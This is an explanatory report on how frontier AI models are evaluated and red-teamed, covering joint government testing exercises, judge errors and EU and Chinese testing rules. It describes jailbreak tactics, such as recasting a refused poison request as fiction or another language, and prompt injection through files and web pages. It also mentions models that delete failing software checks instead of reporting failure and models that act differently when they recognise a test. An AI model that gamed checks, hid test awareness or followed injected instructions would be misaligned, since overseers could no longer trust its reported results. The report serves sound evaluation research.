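# Shared methods for evaluating AI systems, and independent access for red-teaming them

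## What is tested, who tests it, and why results differ

AI evaluation is planned testing of what an artificial intelligence system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Most public argument about it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, points out that companies and governments base decisions about releasing these models partly on such tests. The tests are meant to show, for instance, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and whether its protections would prevent this. But testers use different methods, so readers often cannot compare their results. The company that built a model also usually decides who else may examine it, how closely and for how long.

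### Four things to test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A tester might give the model an old web server with a known flaw and check whether it can write a program that breaks in.

A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. For example, a tester might ask the model to repair a piece of software, make the repair impossible, and count how often the model deletes the automatic checks instead of reporting that it failed.

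Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm. To test them, an evaluator might, for example, ask for instructions for making a poison and, when the model refuses, disguise the request as a scene in a novel or repeat it in another language.

Some evaluators examine the company rather than the model. They might check whether, before releasing a model, the developer ran the tests its own safety policy promises. This kind of review is often called an audit.

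Refusals are the main reason people confuse capability with safeguards. If a model refuses to attack the web server, the capability test records a failure, even though the model might manage the attack easily if someone persuaded it to try. Capability testers therefore often want a version with the safeguards off, while safeguard testers need the version that the public will use. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to record which version they tested and to justify the choice.

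Getting past refusals is one part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Refining prompts on the same questions that produce the final score makes it look more able than it is, and the network's guide counts this practice among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, the guide recommends setting aside 20 to 30% of the questions and not looking at them until the last run.

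### Red-teaming and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. If a model refuses a request, a red team changes its approach and tries again, whereas a benchmark test continues with the next task.

Fixed questions make comparison easier, but they have to be good questions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a request for tips on using adult dating apps among 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Answering that request should not count as a failure. Benchmarks also become less useful when models begin to score near the maximum or when their training data includes the questions.

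Red-teaming is better at finding the worst case. A single working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) proves that a weakness exists, while a failed search is much weaker evidence that there is none. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or funding, and that a team's membership, instructions, tools and number of rounds all affect what it finds.

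People also disagree about what "red-teaming" covers. A 2023 American executive order described it as structured testing for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI" (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found no consensus on its scope, its structure or the criteria for judging it. One company may use the term for a month of work by weapons specialists, and another for an overnight run of machine-written prompts.

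### Who does the testing

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since 2022, but outside testing became a matter of public policy in 2023. On 21 July of that year, according to JD Supra, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's text of those promises, committed them to internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then available. The testing was to cover bias, self-replication, hacking, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and to draw on independent experts. The text did not specify who would choose the experts or how much they would see. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced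 AI. Other countries followed, and in November 2024 the institutes formed the network that wrote the guide above. Its members have since tested some models together. Several institutes have changed their names, and the network has dropped "safety" from its own.

Developers still do most of the testing, and they are in the best position to do it well. They can test any checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and switch off the safeguards. They also have white-box access, which includes the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). Many outsiders have only black-box access, which is limited to the model's inputs and outputs. A developer's report that its model can do something dangerous is fairly credible, because it can lead to delays and stricter controls, though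 a claim of great power can also work as advertising. A developer's assurance that its model is safe deserves more suspicion. At a workshop that Stanford HAI summarised in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said that under the standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

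A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a system but did not develop it and is not owned or governed by the developer. This includes contractors paid by the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, expects outside assessors to confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supply expertise that the developer lacks. A competent contractor can do all of this, and may answer the question in the contract as well as anyone. But the developer chose that question and, depending on the contract, may also control redaction, the removal of confidential material from a report before publication.

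Non-profit organisations and university groups can choose their own questions and refuse fees, but they still need access to the model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent non-profit evaluator, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies. It has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios in July 2026 for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side. Some testers told the same reporters that they now get days with a model where they once had weeks. An independent group's findings therefore deserve trust on what it tested, but they leave doubt about what it had no chance to examine.

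Two arrangements would reduce this dependence. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. It matters most to people who have no agreement with the developer.

Governments have no model to sell, and their specialists may know things about weapons that no company is allowed to know. They can also keep their test questions secret, so that developers can't train on them. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, published by PYMNTS, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that uses such blind datasets. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British institute, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible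 but withhold sensitive details of weapons tests, hacking tests and jailbreaks. When they withhold these details, readers must take part of the result on trust. Governments also have aims besides safety, and the network's guide lists "confident adoption" of AI as a purpose of its work.

### Why two honest testers report different numbers

Suppose two evaluators put the same hundred forbidden requests to the same company's model. Their scores can still differ widely, because each of them has had to settle the following:

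- The prompt. Wording that suits one model can confuse another, so identical wording is not always equal treatment.
- The tools. A model that can run code or search the web can do more than one that only writes text, and it may also find the answers online.
- The number of attempts, and whether one success in many counts as a success.
- The model version. The checkpoint under test may not be the one that the company releases, and some hosting services run a compressed copy that performs worse.
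- The filters, which may be on or off.
- The judge of the answers, who may be a person, a simple search for phrases such as "I can't help", or an automated judge, meaning an AI model that scores another model's answers.

Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate of harmful answers depends on the test as well as the model. Changing the procedure, scoring or sampling changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

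The number of attempts is the clearest example of why results differ. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of single attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that 20 in a row all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. An evaluator who tries each request once would report 5%, while one who tries each request 20 times and counts any success as a break would report 64%. Both results are correct, but the first applies to an attacker who loses the account after one try, and the second to an attacker who can keep trying.

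Published comparisons have mixed the two. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for a new attack on an older Meta model, against 31% for an established rival. The new attack had 392 chances to succeed, while the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases. They then gave the 160 requests mentioned above to a smaller version of the model without any attack, asking each 50 times at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

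The formula correctly converts one evaluator's figure into another's only if all the requests are equally hard. If 5 requests in 100 succeed every time and the other 95 never do, the success rate is again 5% for single attempts, but it is still 5% after 20 attempts. A single-attempt average of 5% is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 64% over 20 attempts, and evaluators need the results for each request to determine the actual figure.

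The choice of judge can matter just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one family of attacks on small open models succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a search for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when scored by an automated judge. Using the same judge throughout does not remove the problem, since a judge may make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that an attack breaks half the time, and a judge that labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge detects 76% of the real successes against system A and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 46%. If it detects 90% against system B and wrongly counts 30%, the measured rate is 60%. System B looks clearly less safe, but the whole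 difference comes from the judge's errors. An effective remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each system.

A score of zero needs as much care. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. At 95% confidence, then, the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 1%. (Kaur puts the minimum for this claim at 299 attempts.) A true rate close to 1% would mean nearly 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success, and 300 rewordings of one question do not count as 300 independent attempts.

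Kaur argues that, for rare harms, making a test better at separating safe models from unsafe ones adds more evidence than making it longer. If a red team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten, a single failed attempt by that team is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The arithmetic is sound, but the rates are invented for illustration, and Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, APIsec. To apply the argument to a real red team, evaluators would need to know how often that team breaks models that are in fact safe.

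These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes act differently when they do. The network's guide calls for evaluators to report any case where a model writes that it suspects a test, and warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. For such a model, three hundred attempts without a failure only limit how often it is likely to fail when it recognises a test, which may differ from how often it fails in use.

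## Governments testing the same models together

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model on the same school arithmetic problems and got scores more than five percentage points apart. They were running a pilot for their network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, shortly before its first meeting, in San Francisco. The network ran two larger exercises in February and July 2025. The institutes shared code, prompts and logs, so secrecy does not explain their disagreements.

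### One model, three institutes

The pilot used Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta had released with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* lists three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains word problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to check whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU asks questions in fourteen languages. Members knew the first two were probably too easy to separate strong models, but they wanted to practise working together and did not expect new findings about Llama.

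| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

For GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. To find out why their scores still differed, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their scoring programs extracted the model's final answer differently, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. If a model reaches the limit before it states its answer, the program marks the question wrong, even if the reasoning was good. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose by more than six points from its original 89.9%. Someone who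 saw only the original score could not have known that the testing software had lowered it.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because of a bug. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining a more detailed prompt. The American F1 score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. (F1 combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains.) Evaluators need the American figure to know the most that a model can do, but the British figure is better for knowing how it performs when a user types a plain question. The network suggested reporting the spread of scores across several prompting strategies.

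Only the American institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its worked examples in English for all fourteen languages, which may explain part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and designed the next exercise around them.

### Ten languages

The February 2025 exercise had a language strand led by Singapore and Japan and a cybersecurity strand led by the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language strand. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They took about 700 prompts from public collections, covering privacy, violent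 crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and produced more than 6,000 new translations. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests on its own systems, and Japan did the same for the Japanese tests. An automated judge scored every answer, then reviewers from the member institutes scored the answers in the languages they knew. Where a reviewer and the judge disagreed, the reviewer's verdict counted.

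On average across the languages, reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model is which. Most languages scored slightly below English, by at most 10 to 15 points. Privacy was an exception, where English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan's own tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text meant to override the model's original instructions. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

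These figures depend on the translations as well as the models. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but assessed the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Reviewers also judged similar answers differently. One model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but the English reviewer thought the answer too vague to help anyone, while the French reviewer thought it detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, but a sizeable minority may come from the reviewers. Some models also ignored the language of the question. In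 one Japanese set, 62% of the answers were in English, so the "Japanese" score partly measured English answers to Japanese questions.

For the cybersecurity strand, the British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and on a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts, making ten attempts at each item. Members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so they had much less to reconcile than after the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives the number of attempts (800 on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark) but no success rates, so outsiders cannot compare their own results with the institute's.

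### When the judge misses unsafe answers

The automated scores in February looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers then disagreed with the automated judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and on 5% or fewer in the other four languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man at a named address would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations and explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

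Errors of this kind can distort a comparison between languages. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in each of two languages, and 10% are unsafe in each. The judge never flags a safe answer, but it misses 20% of the unsafe ones in the first language and 5% in the second. It therefore flags 80 answers in the first language and 95 in the second, for reported rates of 8% and 9.5%. The model looks safer in the language where the judge misses more, even though it is equally unsafe in both. The same errors can also hide most of a real difference, since true rates of 12% and 10% would appear as 9.6% and 9.5%.

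With no false alarms, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by (1 − the miss rate). An evaluator who knows the miss rate for each language can therefore divide it out: 8% / 0.8 and 9.5% / 0.95 both give 10%. Finding the miss rate takes human reviewers. Japan's institute published the counts for 400 answers from each model to one set of Japanese prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
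| Unacceptable according to reviewers | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Flagged by the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |

As in the example, the judge raised no false alarms, but it missed 49% of Model 1's unacceptable answers and 63% of Model 2's, so the miss rate varied between models even within one language. Yet for Model 2, the judge and reviewers disagreed about acceptability on only 19 answers in 400, less than 5%. Overall disagreement, the headline measure in both the February and July exercises, is therefore a poor guide to a judge's quality when harmful answers are rare, and the miss rate would be more useful.

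Japan's institute considered the judge promising as a screening tool because every answer it flagged was unacceptable. But screening this way saves little work, since someone still has to read the hundreds of answers the judge passed to find the unacceptable ones it missed.

Thirty unacceptable answers are also too few for a precise correction. If a judge catches 11 of 30, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%, at 95% confidence. If it then flagged 2.75% of a new batch of similar answers, the true share of unacceptable answers could be between about 5% and 13%. The human labels may not have been fully independent either, because the Japanese reviewers could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided. If this swayed them towards agreeing with the judge, its real miss rate was even higher.

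Other research has found similar results. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which automated judges' average agreement across languages was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use tools to carry them out. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained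 a malicious instruction. In still others the request was careless, such as asking the agent to post a list of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. In February the best results had been near 99%, and Seah and colleagues see the drop as a tentative sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents. The larger model's mean failure rate of 54% includes more than harmful actions, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete a careless one. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution.

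A lack of skill can also make an agent look safe. The smaller model scored 8 points better on leaks in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of Farsi, which made it less able to follow the malicious instructions it came across. They expect its safety in Farsi to fall as its Farsi improves.

Translation caused more trouble than in February because the teams had to translate parts of the tools too. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the tool failed. Singapore's Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, a sensible change that also made the task slightly different. And the numbers were small. With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The larger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi,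 and even that gap is within the margin of about 11 points for a difference between two such rates. (Comparing the languages task by task could narrow it.)

Singapore used two judges this time and kept their verdicts off the reviewers' main sheets. One judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. These rates are higher than February's, but the tasks and models had also changed, and reviewers may disagree with a judge more often when they cannot see its verdict. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were generally too lenient. For instance, they passed agents that had begun a crime and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the reviewers, and in Farsi one judge was mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on leaks. Because the judges erred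 in both directions, no single correction could fix their errors.

### Settings, tools and broken tests

The British institute led the other strand, on cybersecurity. With the EU AI Office and Australia, it ran two open models, identified only as Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on 79 easier exercises called Intercode. In both sets of exercises, the agent has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The teams started from a common set-up with ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time.

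The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Two evaluators using different benchmarks could report "hacking success rates" for Model E that are 57 points apart without either making a mistake.

The teams raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. Model E then tried more than twice as many distinct commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F changed little, probably because its other settings already restricted it to the more likely words. Using the same temperature for two models therefore doesn't make their test conditions equivalent. The report is inconsistent about which model declined. Its detailed results show that Model E did, but its key findings attribute the decline to Model F. *International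 joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's summary, also attributes it to Model F. The detailed results are more credible because they contain the measurements. In the fraud and leakage strand, Korea varied the larger model's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on safety, so a setting that matters in one test may not matter in another.

Removing tools had less effect than the teams expected. When agents lost the tool for running Python programs, they often ran Python through the command line instead. The removal made no significant difference to success in the overall statistical analysis, but on Intercode it increased Model F's use of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) about 120-fold. An evaluator who set a low token limit could easily have recorded those attempts as failures. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but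 doubling its limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.

Repeated attempts were more informative. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so one attempt per task would have been an unreliable measure of its ability. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five.

Some tests were broken. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agents needed a file from the internet that their virtual machine (a simulated computer) could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. An automated scan also found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 Intercode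 tasks that the models usually failed, but in very few of those they usually solved. The test environment may therefore have been part of the reason these tasks were hard. A more capable model might have found a way around the faults. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have underestimated the two models.

### Who ran the tests

The network's ten members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of each member's role and finds that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. In July Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring framework. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the pattern, and the paper notes that the documents do not show whether either country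 wanted a larger role. It also points out that the judges did worst in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili, while India has no member institute and Kenya had little say over how the judges worked.

Some members brought in outside organisations. Australia drew on its national science agency, a university and several private organisations for the July exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

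Having one institute run every test makes the results more uniform, but it removes a check. In the pilot, the institutes discovered their mismatched settings only because three teams had run the same test separately. If Singapore had run GSM8K alone, it might have published 89.9%. In February, Australia and Japan each reran one language, which restored some of this check. For most of the other languages, only one institute ran the test software.

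### From exercises to a guide

In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it says it refocused on the science behind evaluations. The exercises had already been moving in that direction. All three reports emphasize lessons about method over scores, and the February summary says its results should not be used to judge whether any model is safe to release. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the network after July 2025, but Singapore and Korea continued testing together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports their test of how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

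In February 2026 the network's members listed open questions. They met again in Seoul in July, when the network completed its guide for third-party evaluators. The guide has three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use as far as practical, and the cost should be in proportion to what the evaluator learns.

Much of the guide's advice addresses problems that arose in the exercises. Evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts to see each model at its best, which is the distinction behind the SQuAD2.0 scores. They should record sampling settings such as temperature and keep full logs from both the model and the judge, since the pilot teams needed logs to find their mismatch. They should start with small runs, repeat each item and read transcripts of failures, which is how the July teams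 found the misnamed file. The guide also draws heavily on earlier American guidance.

Its advice on judges is sound but incomplete. It recommends checking a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges. When harms are rare, such a sample contains too few harmful answers to estimate how many the judge misses. If 7.5% of answers are unacceptable, as for Model 2 in Japan's test, a random sample of a hundred will include only about seven or eight. An evaluator would need a much larger sample, or a separate collection of answers that people have already judged harmful.

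The guide also leaves out much of what the exercises covered. Its scope excludes red-teaming, propensity tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, and it gives no procedure for translating a test. The network plans to address agents next.

The guide acknowledges that nobody has settled whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, which steps a poorly funded evaluator should prioritize, or how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model does not mention it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three papers that take up questions from February, each by a single institute rather than the whole network. Singapore's paper covers how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. France's recommends that evaluators with few resources first decide which results would change someone's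 decision, and begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's makes the case for openness mentioned earlier.

The network's reports show how hard it is to decide what to publish. The pilot names its model and gives each institute's scores. The February report names two models but hides which scores belong to which, and the July report names none. Anonymity may stop newspapers from ranking models based on a small trial, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test on the same model or comparing the results with other published figures.

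Members have also not settled how rigid the format of a report should be. The guide lists many things to record but prescribes no fixed form. A fixed form would let readers quickly see what an evaluator had left out, but its designers would have to know in advance which details matter. The pilot teams learned that answer extraction mattered only after comparing their logs. Members also answer to different laws, so a form that suits one government may omit what another requires.

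### Public models and unreleased ones

Llama-3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were all public before the institutes tested them. The smaller agent and both cybersecurity models tested in July also had open weights. Seah and colleagues describe the larger agent only as closed-weight, so it may or may not have been on sale already, but nothing in their account suggests special access to an unreleased model. The exercises therefore show that governments can reconcile their methods when they can all use the same model for as long as they need and no developer can object to their sharing the model's outputs.

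The American and British institutes took a different approach in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), on Claude, and NIST, on o1, describe the tests as "separate but complementary". This is a reasonable way to cover more risks in a limited period of access. But if each institute runs different tests, an error like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K score can go unnoticed, because nobody else has a figure that should match it.

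To repeat the pilot on an unreleased model, the institutes would all need access to the same checkpoint, and the developer would have to let them exchange logs of its outputs. They would also need time to compare those logs and rerun the tests. In the pilot, they met weekly over October and November to align their tests of a public model on easy benchmarks. The network's exercises have not shown that several governments can do the same before a developer's release date.

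## What the EU, China, the United States and the United Kingdom ask tests to show

Nothing depended on the scores in the network's exercises, which made it easier for the institutes to agree on settings. National rules attach consequences to test results, and governments want those results to answer different questions. To compare them, imagine that a Californian company has built Heron, a general-purpose model that writes, translates and programs about as well as any in the world. The company wants to offer it as a chat service in the European Union, China, the United States and the United Kingdom. (The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, but following one model makes the rules easier to compare.)

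| | EU | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission in some cases | Provider; regulators can check | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
| Main harms | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | 31 risks, from subversion to copyright | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Similar to the US, plus weak safeguards |
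| Pass mark | No fixed score | 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusals | None | None |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the Commission and the developer | Provider and regulators | Government and developer | Government and developer; the public sees some |
| Can the state compel access? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Heron is well above that. Its developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, but the Act doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a score. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

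A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Heron's developer decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept and explains why. It then reports its reasoning and results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In effect, Heron passes if the AI Office does not dispute the developer's argument. The public may see only a summary.

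Signatories also promise to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. NPR describes third-party evaluation under the AI Act as recommended but not required.

The evaluators must receive "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the code lets "appropriate" mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but does not define these in practical terms. They propose three access levels to make the requirement more specific. They also note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heron's developer could therefore cite the code and argue that a few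 days of black-box access is normal practice, while an evaluator could cite the same wording and argue that the state of the art includes access to activations and a version without safeguards.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test Heron itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a guide to the relevant part of the Act, says such tests are for checking compliance and investigating systemic risk. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can test a model when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or when a panel of scientific advisers raises a formal alert. These tests are not a routine step before release, so Heron might never undergo one. But a developer that refuses the Commission's demand for access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever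 is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand, among other things, a model's weights, its source code, the servers that run it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can use. It must set a deadline, and it can specify a minimum speed. An evaluator limited to one request a minute would need three weeks to make the 30,000 attempts it takes to rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, since the company could otherwise read the questions and train the model on them before the next evaluation.

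The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, or have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would probably have excluded many of the people most experienced in testing unreleased models. Heron's developer can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

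In urgent cases, the Commission can keep Heron off the market on preliminary evidence that its developer has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must show the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Business secrets stay confidential, so outsiders may never learn exactly what the tests found. The powers are too new for anyone to judge how readily the Commission will use them, or whether it has enough specialists to make good use of a model's weights.

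### China

In China, the company would have to assess Heron's answers before launching the service. Rules in force since August 2023 require a safety assessment and a filing with regulators for services that can influence public opinion, as a popular chatbot can. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, supports this process and took effect on 1 November 2025. The provider assesses its own service against the standard, and regulators and outside testing bodies can use it for their checks.

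The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The remaining two, badly wrong answers and unhelpful ones, apply to services such as medical advice. The list does not name hacking or biological weapons, although a tester could place either under national security.

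| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky questions, answers checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Risky questions, answers checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
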